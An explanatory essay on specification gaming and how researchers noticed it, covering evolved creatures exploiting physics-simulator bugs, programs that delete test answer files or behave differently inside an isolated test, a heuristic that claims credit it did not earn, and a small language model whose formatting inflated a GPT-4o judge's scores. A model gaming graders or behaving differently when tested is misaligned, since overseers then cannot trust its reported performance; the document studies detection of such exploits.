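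The best-known examples come from the work behind Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), a four-minute video of creatures made of jointed blocks that swim, walk and jump. Sims evolved their bodies and control networks together. The computer scored each creature after about ten simulated seconds. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation.

### Creatures that fell over for speed

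On land, the score was the creature's average speed over the ground. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that the creatures at first evolved tall, stiff bodies that fell over, rather than clever limbs. Some added a somersault to travel a little further.

A creature scored on average speed can do well by growing tall and falling over. When a uniform tower of height H tips over around its base and lies still, its centre moves sideways by H/2. Over a ten-second test, that is an average speed of H/20 per second, so a two-metre tower scores 0.1 metres per second and a ten-metre tower scores 0.5, without having to coordinate any legs. Most creatures in the early generations hardly move, so even a short tower does well, and every mutation that makes it taller raises its score. *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* (2011) states more generally that cheaters are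 much more likely to arise by chance than creatures with coordinated, repeating movements.

A falling tower obeys the laws of physics. It converts potential energy that it has because the simulator built it standing up. To fix this, Sims let each creature settle before the test, with no friction and no muscle force, until its centre of mass stopped sinking.

The same trick still appears in more recent simulations. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024), some simulated robots evolved into "leaning towers" that grew ever taller and tipped over instead of walking.

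### How a simulator can create energy

Some of Sims's swimmers broke the laws of physics by twitching small body parts very quickly to move through the water at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the explicit Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion in steps.

The method takes the velocity and force at the start of each step and treats them as constant until the end. Consider a part that swings back and forth, with position x, velocity v and a frequency of ω radians per second. If each step lasts Δt seconds, then

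new x = x + vΔt

new v = v − ω²xΔt.

The energy of the swing is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into that expression gives

new energy = (1 + (ωΔt)²) × old energy.

A real oscillator without friction keeps its energy constant, so all of this growth is error. On a graph of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle. Each Euler step moves along the tangent instead of the curve, so it always ends slightly outside the circle.

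Suppose ω is 20 per second, which is about three swings a second, and Δt is 0.01 seconds. Then ωΔt is 0.2, and the energy grows by 4 percent at each step. After 100 steps, or one second, it has grown by a factor of 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about fifty.

If the same part swings ten times more slowly, it gains only 4 percent in the whole second, so the method can work well for ordinary movement and fail badly for fast movement. Over t seconds the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(ω²Δt·t), so doubling the frequency makes the exponent four times as large. Any mutation that made a fin twitch faster could therefore give the creature much more free energy.

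The fiftyfold figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate of Sims's error. The step length in his early simulator isn't on record, and a swimmer, unlike a frictionless oscillator, loses energy to the water and gains some from its muscles.

By the same formula, halving the step to 0.005 seconds reduces the oscillator's energy growth over one second from about fiftyfold to about sevenfold. An engineer can therefore check a fast swimmer without video by running it again with half the step length and comparing the speeds. The speed should drop a lot if it came from integration error and stay roughly the same otherwise.

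Ray's *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* (2000) reports Sims's comment that the physics took more than 95 percent of a run's computing time, so halving the time step for every creature would nearly double it. Retesting only the few best creatures with a shorter step would add very little.

A better integration method helps more. Sims's later simulator used a Runge–Kutta method, which samples the forces several times within each step. His variant also estimated the error and shortened the step when necessary. The classic fourth-order version, applied to the oscillator above with the same 0.01-second step, loses less than 0.01 percent of the energy in a second.

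The jumpers exploited a different fault, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to impossibly strong grasshoppers.

Here a hard bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a two-kilogram creature starts from a settled position and has three joints, each able to deliver at most 5 watts. If it pushes for one second before it leaves the ground, its joints can supply at most 15 joules. Lifting a mass m by a height h takes mgh joules, where g is 9.8, so the creature can raise its centre of mass by at most

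15 / (2 × 9.8) = 0.77 metres.

A three-metre jump would prove that something was wrong, much as a program that runs faster than its chip allows must contain a fault or a timing error.

### How Sims found the faults

No available account records whether Sims first noticed an impossible speed or something odd on the screen. Lehman and colleagues call the swimmers' speeds unrealistic and explain the fault, but they don't say how it was found. Sims links to a video of "bloopers", which he describes as outtakes in which unexpected methods of cheating were discovered, but he could have made that video whichever way he found them.

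Sims routinely inspected the most successful creatures from each evolution, and he was making an animation, so he would have seen a twitching swimmer eventually even if its speed had looked ordinary. It therefore seems more likely that he noticed the problem by watching the creatures than by looking at their scores. This is only an inference, so the towers, twitchers and jumpers all belong under "trigger unknown".

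### Krcah's jumpers

Peter Krcah, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, later used a different simulator to breed creatures to jump as high as possible. His is the clearest case in this field of a researcher seeing a strange score before seeing the behavior that produced it.

Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it also occasionally produced tall towers that scored well without moving. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm scores 14.5 cm, while a 30 cm tower scores 15 cm by standing still.

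To correct this, Krcah changed the score. It now took the block that started closest to the ground and measured how high it got during the test. A motionless tower would score next to nothing, because its lowest block stays on the floor.

Lehman and colleagues report that Krcah was surprised by the output of the new experiment. Some of the creatures were extremely tall and had improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. At the start it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the somersault swung the foot, which was the block the computer was measuring, high into the air.

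The new score had closed one loophole and opened another. In symbols, let hᵢ(t) be the height of block i at time t, and let k be the block that is lowest at the start. Krcah's corrected score was

the largest value of hₖ(t) during the test.

Sims had scored his jumpers by the greatest height of their lowest part. If the computer picks the lowest part afresh at every moment, that score is

the largest value, during the test, of the smallest hᵢ(t).

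In a somersault, the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air, so the height of the creature's lowest point stays close to zero. A creature can raise this score only by getting its whole body off the ground.

A tenfold improvement over a past record is large but possible. Krcah wanted higher jumps, and as far as he knew, the new score had worked better. Checking the results against an energy limit would not have ruled out an exploit, because a heavy head can fall and swing up a light foot without breaking any physical law. The creatures' height was a useful second hint, since towers had already exploited the earlier score. If the improvement was over the 7 cm jumps, the foot rose to nearly 70 cm, which a pole of about that length could reach by turning upside down.

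The order of events is unusually clear here. In the account, which Krcah co-wrote, he was surprised when he examined the figures and discovered the somersaults when he watched the creatures. But the account is short and was written for a collection of good stories. It also doesn't show that the exploit would have gone unnoticed without the strange number, because anyone who breeds jumping creatures will probably want to see them jump. It leaves out how Krcah noticed the static towers in the earlier experiment, so we know what prompted the discovery in only one of these two cases from the same project.

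### Robots that vibrated, and an arm that learned slowly

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that saved time by adjusting its step length. It used shorter steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer steps for robots with few. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution reduced the robots to a handful of cells. The steps were then long enough for the bottom cells to sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator pushed them out with an upward force, and this added energy let the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

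A simplified model shows why the step length mattered so much. Suppose a cell of mass m hits the ground at speed v, and the simulator pushes it out with a spring of stiffness k. The cell can travel up to vΔt into the ground before the simulator notices. The spring then holds up to ½k(vΔt)² of energy that nothing supplied, on top of the cell's own ½mv². The cell's energy can therefore grow by a factor of up to

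1 + kΔt²/m.

The cell would bounce on that spring at frequency ω = √(k/m), so this is 1 + (ωΔt)², the same factor as in the Euler example. Doubling the time step makes the free energy four times as large.

The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how they calculated the step length. There is no record of how they first noticed the vibration. A plot of the average number of cells could have given a warning by showing the robots shrinking towards the smallest size allowed, though the shrinkage alone wouldn't have explained why small robots did so well.

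In another case, the first sign was a drop in training speed. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control a simulated robot arm called OSCAR-6, which had to reach a target point in midair. They had recently modified the simulator, and evolution now took five times as long. When they observed the arm, they found that its main motor was disabled, so it couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. It repeated this until it reached the target.

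Evolution in the new experiments was five times slower than in the earlier ones, which served as a baseline. Lehman and colleagues call the slow evolution strange and then describe what the observation revealed, so the slowdown was probably the first sign of the exploit. They don't say outright that it prompted anyone to look.

It is only loosely a reward exploit, though, because the arm did reach its targets and the fault made the task harder instead of creating a shortcut.

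### Checks that run without anyone watching

A program can check every creature against a physical limit, which no person could do by eye. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey (2001) describe rebuilding Sims's system on ordinary PCs with MathEngine, a commercial physics engine. Their creatures sometimes moved with forces and velocities too great for the engine to resolve. Numerical errors then built up until the creature "exploded", its body parts apparently flying off in random directions.

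They used two automatic checks:

- MathEngine issued warnings when a simulation was close to failing. The program counted the warnings for each creature and stopped the test if the count passed a threshold.
- Throughout the test, the program looked for signs that the creature had already exploded, such as very high velocities, and stopped the test at once if it found them.

Taylor and Massey generally used a step of 0.05 seconds, a compromise between stability and speed. With steps of that length, the earlier explicit Euler oscillator would double its energy at every step, increasing it by a factor of about a million in a second. MathEngine worked differently, but the example illustrates how quickly a long step can turn fast movement into nonsense. Taylor and Massey also tried other engines and concluded that any evolutionary system of this kind would probably need such checks, because evolution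 almost inevitably finds an engine's weak points.

Later projects used similar filters. *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* describes a validity test that each creature had to pass before evaluation. The test discarded creatures likely to cause numerical instability and those with no chance of moving or sensing. The filter in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* removed an average of 0.20 percent of the robots in each run. That is roughly 20,000 rejections per run, since each run explored about ten million robots, too many for anyone to check by watching.

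Other researchers tried to prevent the errors. Miconi and Channon, in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, replicated Sims's work but limited the joints to a motor force of 4 newtons and a turning speed of 4 radians per second. They also left the first 12.5 simulated seconds of each 100-second test unscored, so that a creature earned nothing for merely falling over during that time.

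The soft robots in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) could change their action only once every five steps, which limits the rapid movement that might destabilise the simulation.

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved e-pucks, small wheeled robots used in teaching and research, describes two further precautions. The researchers still name the exploitation of simulator flaws as the risk of evolving robots in simulation. They rebuilt the e-puck in a new physics engine and verified each component before using it, which would very likely have caught OSCAR-6's dead motor. They also cite earlier work by Jakobi and colleagues, which found that careful validation and a suitable amount of random noise narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Noise should be particularly effective against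 tricks that depend on an exact coincidence, such as two corners meeting at a particular angle.

### What the limits miss

A speed limit has to be high enough to allow good creatures, so it also allows moderate exploits. If swimmers that don't exploit the physics reach one metre per second and the limit is ten, a creature can triple that speed with energy created by simulator errors and still pass. Drag can hold it at that speed indefinitely, so its speed doesn't keep growing until it exceeds the limit. The limit may even guide the search, because evolution then favours creatures that gain as much energy as possible while staying below it.

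Limits on joint speed still allow quick twitches of small parts. A joint that swings with amplitude A (in radians) and angular frequency ω reaches a top speed of Aω. With a maximum of 4 radians per second, it can still swing at the troublesome frequency of 20 per second if its amplitude is at most 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Miconi and Channon don't report any creature doing this, and their time step was short, but the speed limit alone wouldn't have prevented it.

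A program can check the physics more directly by comparing the change in a creature's energy over each step with the work its muscles did, minus the energy it lost to friction and water. Any large difference is an error in the simulation. This should catch Sims's twitching swimmers and corner-knocking jumpers, and Cheney's vibrating robots, even when their speeds are moderate. Collisions make this check harder, because the simulator has to work out how much energy each impact should absorb.

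An energy check would not catch a tower that falls over or a pole that somersaults. Taylor and Massey ran into several harmless-looking exploits like these, in which the simulated physics worked correctly. Some swimmers gave a single push at the start of the test and then coasted to a halt, which was enough to beat most of the random creatures in the early generations. Others started folded up and gradually unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any real travel.

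Taylor and Massey tried scoring creatures by the body part that had moved least, which makes unfolding much less rewarding. To discourage swimmers that pushed only once, they gave more weight to movement late in the test, as Sims had done. This helped somewhat, but populations still often got stuck with such swimmers. Longer tests might also have helped, though runs would have taken longer, and Taylor and Massey point out that no test is long enough to guarantee that a creature will keep moving afterwards.

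A limit on large values also misses faults that produce small values. In Robert Feldt's simulator of aircraft braking, an overflow could turn an enormous force into zero.

Whether broken physics is unwelcome depends on the experimenter's goal, so a program can't determine it. Tom Ray bred virtual creatures in the physics engine MathEngine, choosing the parents himself by their looks. He deliberately kept some whose body parts flew apart and then came back together, and rejected only those that the engine couldn't restore. Taylor and Massey would have wanted their program to stop such creatures, but Ray considered them a success.

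### A normal curve and a flying robot

In *EC surprising us again* (University of Tsukuba, March 2026), a teacher describes a case in which the numbers showed no sign of a problem. A student working on soft robots wanted to make the results of evolution more reliable and planned to use an island model, in which several populations evolve separately. The teacher first asked the student to try a simple task with a standard genetic algorithm, the most common form of artificial evolution.

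The student finished the task and sent a graph of the best robot's fitness in each generation. Fitness started low, rose and settled at a higher value, as the teacher would expect from a working algorithm. But the teacher knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. The video showed the robot flying away, because it had evolved to exploit a bug in the physics simulation.

The teacher asked for the video because of experience with the problem, not because of anything in the graph. If the teacher had relied on the graph, the student would presumably have gone on to build the island model on a faulty simulator.

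The curves from Miconi and Channon's replication help explain why the graph looked ordinary. They plotted 15 runs in which creatures evolved to move along the ground, and most of the curves had the same three phases. The score stayed low while no creature could keep moving, rose quickly once one developed a repeating movement, and levelled off when evolution could refine that movement no further. An exploit can produce the same curve, because a crude version of the trick can appear by chance and then improve over generations until no improvements are left.

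The height of the plateau might have been more informative than its shape, but the Tsukuba account doesn't discuss whether the final value was physically plausible. Miconi and Channon's runs without exploits settled at noticeably different levels because each population converged on its own way of moving, so one unusually high plateau would not have stood out much even when compared with reference runs.

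Measuring something other than fitness would probably have worked. If the task was to move along the ground, a program could easily check whether a robot spent most of its test in the air. The check would have to consider the whole body, since one simulated robot legitimately walked on its elbows with its feet in the air, and it would have to allow for creatures that hop. Someone would also have to think of flight beforehand, whereas the teacher needed only a general suspicion and a video.

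According to the University of Tsukuba account, researchers should never rely on numerical indicators alone. It describes virtual robots as an easy case because they are so simple to visualise, and says the same thing could happen in more opaque problems, where there may be no video to watch.

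## Exploits with nothing to watch: aircraft braking, program repair and digital organisms

Researchers who evolved programs to repair software or set brake pressure could not watch the programs work, so they relied mostly on numbers. In several cases, they reported that a strange number led them to look for a fault.

### Aircraft brakes that were perfect too early

In 1997, Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden was evolving programs to stop landing aircraft. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the brake pressure on the drums. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, sets out the requirements. The program chooses a new pressure for every 10 metres of cable, knowing only how much cable is out and how fast the drums are turning. It must handle aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg arriving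 at 30 to 100 metres per second, and stop them within 335 metres. It must also stay below three limits:

- 360 kilonewtons of force in the cable or tape
- 2.8 g of deceleration for the pilot
- a maximum force on the hook, which depends on the aircraft's mass and speed

A program collects penalty points in each simulated landing, mostly for breaking these requirements, and a perfect program has a total of zero.

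Feldt thought this was a difficult problem and expected evolution to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, it almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions that braked even heavy bombers very efficiently, which made him suspicious.

A search of the evolutionary algorithm turned up no bug, so the next suspect was the physics simulator, which Feldt had taken over from earlier research in the department. The simulator miscalculated the force when the hook attaches to the cable. Some programs braked so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero.

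For example, suppose a simulator stores the force in a single byte, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a result is larger than 255, the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256.

| True force | Stored force |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 255 | 255 |
| 256 | 0 |
| 300 | 44 |
| 512 | 0 |

A controller that brakes with a force of 200 gets the penalty for 200, while one that brakes with 512 gets no penalty at all. Simulators normally use much larger numbers, but whole numbers can roll over in the same way at a higher limit. (Lehman and colleagues call the case a floating-point overflow. Standard floating-point numbers turn into "infinity" instead of rolling over, so there was probably a whole number somewhere in the calculation.)

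A recorded force of zero implied no strain on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so it earned a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues don't explain how an aircraft that met no resistance could have stopped in time. The scoring that Feldt published in 1998 heavily penalised running past 335 metres. The zero may have replaced the force in only some steps of the simulation, or the scoring may have been different in 1997.

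The exploit probably appeared so early because very large numbers are easy to produce. Feldt's programs could always add, subtract, multiply and divide, and a random program that multiplies the drum speed by itself a few times will output a huge pressure value. With 1,000 programs in the population, as in the published experiment, the first generation would probably have contained some programs like this. Good braking is much harder, because the program doesn't receive the aircraft's mass as an input and has to estimate it from how the drums behave.

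Simple physics could have directed the search to the simulator sooner. To stop an aircraft with kinetic energy E within a distance d, the brakes must apply an average force of at least E/d, if air resistance and friction in the tyres are negligible. The most energetic aircraft in Feldt's requirements carry 88.1 million joules, so the average force is at least

88,100,000 / 335 = 263,000 newtons,

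or 263 kilonewtons. If the log shows such an aircraft stopping within 335 metres and a peak force of 50 kilonewtons on its hook, the simulated physics must be wrong.

Feldt's later experiments indicate how programs score on this task without an exploit. In the 1998 study, he ran evolution 80 times for 200 generations each and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. On average, these programs failed 1,299 landings, and the best of them failed 392. Feldt concluded in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002) that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. Near-perfect scores after a few generations were therefore even less plausible than he could have known in 1997.

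Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, analysed 400 evolved programs and found that the main difficulty was stopping heavy aircraft at high speed, the same task on which the suspicious early solutions had done so well. None of the 400 programs exceeded the limit on cable force in four million test landings. The simulator had once turned huge forces into zero, so an engineer might want to check that the measurement still worked. But a working simulator could also give this result, because two tapes share the load. Even a 263-kilonewton stop needs only about 130 kilonewtons from each tape if they pull straight back, far below the limit of 360. Feldt suggested that a weaker and possibly cheaper cable might do.

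Lehman and colleagues don't describe how Feldt repaired the overflow. An obvious repair is to stop the simulation and fail the program whenever a force goes outside the range the computer can store. In his 1998 paper, Feldt stressed that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, because it evaluates every program and is therefore a single point of failure.

Retellings of the case tend to leave out the suspicious score. *A perfect score* quotes Derek Thompson's 2018 version from *The Atlantic*, in which the AI crashed the plane over and over, "presumably killing all the virtual people on board". The quoted passage doesn't mention Feldt's doubts about the early success. Lehman and colleagues describe an enormous force but no crash, though they also move the aircraft from Feldt's runway to an aircraft carrier.

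### Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit

Unlike Feldt, who distrusted a score that was too good, Douglas Lenat was at first delighted with one. His program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, invented its own heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems. Each heuristic had a "worth" of up to 1,000, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery.

In 1983, Lenat reported that one of the first heuristics Eurisko invented had quickly reached a worth of 999. He examined it with some excitement but couldn't understand what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, he saw that it added its name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko produced a valuable new conjecture, and made no discoveries of its own.

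Lenat inspected the heuristic because of its score, but he was trying to understand a success rather than find a fault. He presumably became suspicious only when the heuristic's contents didn't explain its worth. A worth of 999 was within the permitted range, and a brilliant heuristic would have received about the same. The score still gave him a good reason to inspect this heuristic before the others, which was enough for him to find the exploit.

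Comparing similar runs with the heuristic switched on and off could also have exposed the trick, without anyone needing to understand the code. Eurisko should make more valuable discoveries with a useful heuristic switched on than with it off. If it makes about 40 in both runs, the heuristic isn't contributing much.

Preventing the exploit was harder than finding it. Eurisko's heuristics could change the program's own code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually protected a small part of the code so that the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

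### Many perfect programs at once

GenProg, which repaired faulty software by artificial evolution, often produced perfect scores, so a perfect score alone was not a sign of an exploit. Its creators look back on it in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

GenProg scores each altered copy of a faulty program by how many of the user's tests it passes, and stops when a copy passes them all, including those that expose the bug. Le Goues and colleagues point out that tests only partly describe what a program should do, so it is always possible to write a wrong program that passes them all.

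Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, gives examples from GenProg's early years. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program output an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. A small web server called nullhttpd had an exploitable bug in its code for POST requests, which send data to the server. The five ordinary tests covered things like fetching a page, so GenProg removed the POST function. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

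The scores in both cases were exactly what the users hoped for. In another GenProg experiment, the anomaly was that many programs reached perfect scores at the same time.

In that experiment, the tests compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files, and gave better scores for smaller differences. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. When the researchers inspected these programs by hand, they found them still clearly broken. One program had deleted all the files of correct output when it ran. With those files missing, the test gave perfect scores to that program and its peers.

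This kind of flaw is easy to write by accident. Suppose a script runs a tool that prints every line where two files differ, then counts the printed lines. If one file is missing, the tool prints only an error message, which the script ignores. The script therefore counts zero differences and gives full marks.

A sudden jump across the population is good evidence of a fault in the test, because real improvements don't usually spread that quickly. A useful mutation starts in one program and reaches others through copying. If each perfect program leaves two perfect copies in the next generation, it takes six generations for one to become 64.

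Alternatively, many programs could find a repair independently in the same generation. Suppose 100 programs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a repair in a given generation. The chance that five or more succeed together is about 1 in 14 million. It is far more likely that something changed for all of them at once, and they all share the test and the machine that runs it.

The order of the scores can also help identify which program deleted the files. If the computer tests the programs one at a time, the scores are ordinary until the deletion and perfect from then on, so the first program with a perfect score deleted the files. This is less clear if many programs run in parallel.

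This argument works only when the candidates vary separately. In reinforcement learning, many copies of the same policy may play at once, and each update changes all of them, so they can all legitimately improve together.

Retesting the original program is a simple way to confirm the fault. That program has a known bug, so if it passes, the test must be broken. GenProg already checked that the original program compiled, failed the tests that exposed the bug and passed all the others. Weimer says this check caught a large fraction of the team's early difficulties in reproducing bugs. Repeating it after every generation would have exposed the missing files almost immediately.

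Lehman and colleagues say that in all their GenProg cases, the researchers solved the problem by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour, but they don't say exactly how the researchers stopped programs from deleting the files. The researchers could have counted a missing file as a failure, or put the files where the evolving programs couldn't delete them.

Before using any test, Weimer also recommends asking whether an empty program, a program stuck in an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. A researcher can find out by running one of each, before evolution has produced anything to inspect.

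The question about crashes came from experience. When GenProg worked on PHP, a programming language, its testing code and PHP's used different rules for reading the number that Unix returns when a program ends, so a program that always crashed could pass. Weimer doesn't give the numbers, but the usual Unix convention suggests how this happened. Unix returns 256 if a program ends with error code 1, and may return 11 if it crashes by accessing memory it shouldn't. To recover the error code, the testing code divides by 256 and drops the remainder. This gives 1 for the ordinary error but 0, which normally means success, for the crash.

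Other GenProg exploits left traces outside the score. To get around a limit on processor time, some programs slept forever, using almost none. Comparing processor time with elapsed time would have made them easy to spot. Other programs sent the developers so much email that Amazon, which hosted the programs, warned the team that it looked like a spammer.

People can read a repair's code and still disagree about whether it is an exploit. Le Goues and colleagues describe a trial in which GenProg automatically repaired a vulnerable web server. They considered repairs that closed a security hole but disabled part of a function, and found no statistically significant change in the server's responses to past PHP requests. They argue that removing a function may be acceptable if the vulnerability is severe and nobody is available to fix it properly. That argument could justify deleting nullhttpd's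 POST function as an emergency measure, but not deleting the answer files.

### A growth rate that should have stayed level

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University found an exploit because a curve rose when the experiment's design should have kept it level. He was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. They have no explicit fitness function, but those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so the replication rate serves as the score.

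Organisms in this system could speed up their replication by performing certain tasks, which earned them faster execution of their code. Ofria wanted to study something else, namely how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To separate the two effects, he tried to block every mutation that increased the replication rate. Lehman and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Pause the system whenever a mutation occurs.
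2. Put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measure how fast it replicates.
3. Remove the mutant if it replicates faster than its parent, and otherwise return it to the population.

Ofria expected that replication rates could no longer improve. They stayed constant at first, but later began to rise again.

This is close to breaking a hard bound. If every mutant replicates at the same rate in the test as in the population, and the system removes every mutant that is faster than its parent, no lineage can speed up. The fastest of the original organisms could still take over and raise the average, but that would happen early, not after a plateau. So either the system wasn't removing the faster mutants, or they replicated at a different rate in the test than in the population.

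After what Lehman and colleagues call a period of surprise and confusion, Ofria found the explanation. He had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the system judged them slower than their parents and put them back in the population. There, the inputs varied, and they replicated faster than before.

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the population. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of not doing it during the test and so passing. Once back in the population, it could benefit from the task.

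More testing would have reduced this problem without eliminating it. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p on each occasion, and the system removes it if it performs the task in any of k separate tests. Its chance of getting through is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

With ten tests, an organism that performs the task half the time gets through once in 1,024 attempts, while one that performs it 5 percent of the time gets through about 60 percent of the time. The second organism's advantage is much smaller, but small advantages can add up over many generations. Mutations also keep producing new organisms, so even a type that rarely passes may eventually get through.

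Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent, instead of in the isolated test, and removing in real time any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Behaving differently in a test no longer helped an organism, because the system measured replication in the population itself.

The same curve led Ofria to the problem and then let him check his repair. If he had stopped looking at it after changing the inputs, he might have believed the repair had worked.

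### Networks too simple for their scores

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune ran an experiment in which the scores looked fine but the networks that produced them were an odd size. The researchers were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it knows when it learns something new. They evolved networks that controlled simple agents and could change their own connections during an agent's life.

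Each agent met a series of objects, some food and some poison, several times and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so evolution couldn't build the answers into the network and each agent had to learn them for itself.

Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers were surprised to find high-performing networks with almost no connections or internal neurons. These networks didn't use most of their sensory input. They seemed to be learning which objects were poisonous without being able to tell the objects apart.

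Closer analysis showed that food and poison always alternated. The networks had evolved a much simpler rule, to reverse the most recent reward. An agent that followed it could eat every other item indefinitely without any information about the objects.

Suppose food and poison are equally common and appear in random order. A network that can't identify the objects will be right half the time on average, whatever it does with its past rewards. Its chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 right is about one in 50,000. If the items alternate, the same network can get 19 or 20 right every time. So when a network that ignores the objects does this well, there must be a pattern in the order or some other clue that the researchers have overlooked.

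A very small network isn't proof of an exploit, since some programs that looked impossibly small have turned out to be valid. Two further tests could have settled the matter here. The first is to disconnect the remaining senses that identify the object. If the score stays the same, the network wasn't using them. The second is to shuffle the objects, which should lower the score to about half if the network relies on their order.

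Watching the agents would probably have been less helpful. An agent that ate all the food and left all the poison would have looked like a very good learner. An observer could have noticed the alternation in a long enough recording, but only by watching the order of the objects instead of the agent's choices.

The repair was simple. The researchers presented the food and poison in random order, so that reversing the last reward no longer worked.

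## Language models: a sudden jump in training, and curves that give no warning

In April 2026, Jinyan Su published *When the Judge Gets Played*, an account of an exploit that first showed up as a strange training curve. In a project unrelated to exploits, Su had been training small language models to decline questions that have no answer, while staying good at mathematics and general knowledge. Su reports that one of the 16 training runs had a curve unlike any of the others.

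### A jump at step 400

The 16 runs combined four base models with four mixtures of training tasks. One mixture contained only questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer to these questions by comparing it with the correct one from the dataset. An answer earned 1 if GPT-4o marked it correct and 0 otherwise.

GPT-4o also graded the regular tests, which included 150 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that none of the models trained on.

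One run trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA alone. Its SimpleQA score stayed at about 5% for roughly 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period.

A score of 95% is possible in principle, but it looked suspicious because the reference runs stayed flat. Three of them trained Qwen3-4B on different task mixtures, and three trained other models on HotpotQA alone. If training on HotpotQA were a good way to learn SimpleQA, at least one of those other models should have improved too.

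The score was also implausible because the test relied on factual knowledge. Practice on one set of questions can teach a model to reason or phrase its answers better, but it can't supply unrelated facts that the model has never seen. A gain of a few points would have been believable, but to reach 95% without an exploit, a small model would have had to learn a huge number of facts.

GenProg's sudden perfect scores were a sign of a problem with the test because many programs had improved at once. Here only one run improved, but it improved on two sets of questions at the same time, and GPT-4o graded both.

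### What the judge was rewarding

Su checked whether each answer contained the correct answer from the dataset, or at least its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge marked 47 of the suspicious model's answers correct (31.3%), but only 10 of the 150 (6.7%) contained the correct answer. About 40 of the 47 didn't contain it.

Word matching can miss a correct paraphrase, and it can count an answer as correct when it mentions the right name but asserts something else. Those errors should affect every model, but the other models had no comparable gap between their judge and word-matching scores. The untrained Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 5.3% with the judge and 8.0% with word matching.

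The 31.3% is also far below the 95% on the training curve. Su treats the fixed sample as the cleaner measurement but doesn't explain the difference, so although the exploit clearly exists, its size is uncertain.

An unreliable judge was another possible explanation. Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five times, and the score averaged 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Between 95% and 97% of the answers got the same grade every time, so the judge was repeating the same mistakes.

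The answers had an unusual style, with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. To test whether the style was inflating the judge's scores, Su had GPT-4o rewrite several models' answers in a more structured format without changing their content, and then graded them again. Su later repeated this with a different rewriting model.

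| Model and test | Original score | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Suspicious run, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Suspicious run, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Rewriting raised the untrained model's scores by 7 to 15 points. Su concludes that the judge gives higher scores to structured answers, and that the suspicious model gained little from rewriting because it had already learned a style that scored well. Three of the suspicious model's four results fit that explanation, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the rewriting, about as much as the untrained model's. The rewriting models may also have added some correct facts. Su doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the correct answer, which would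 have settled this.

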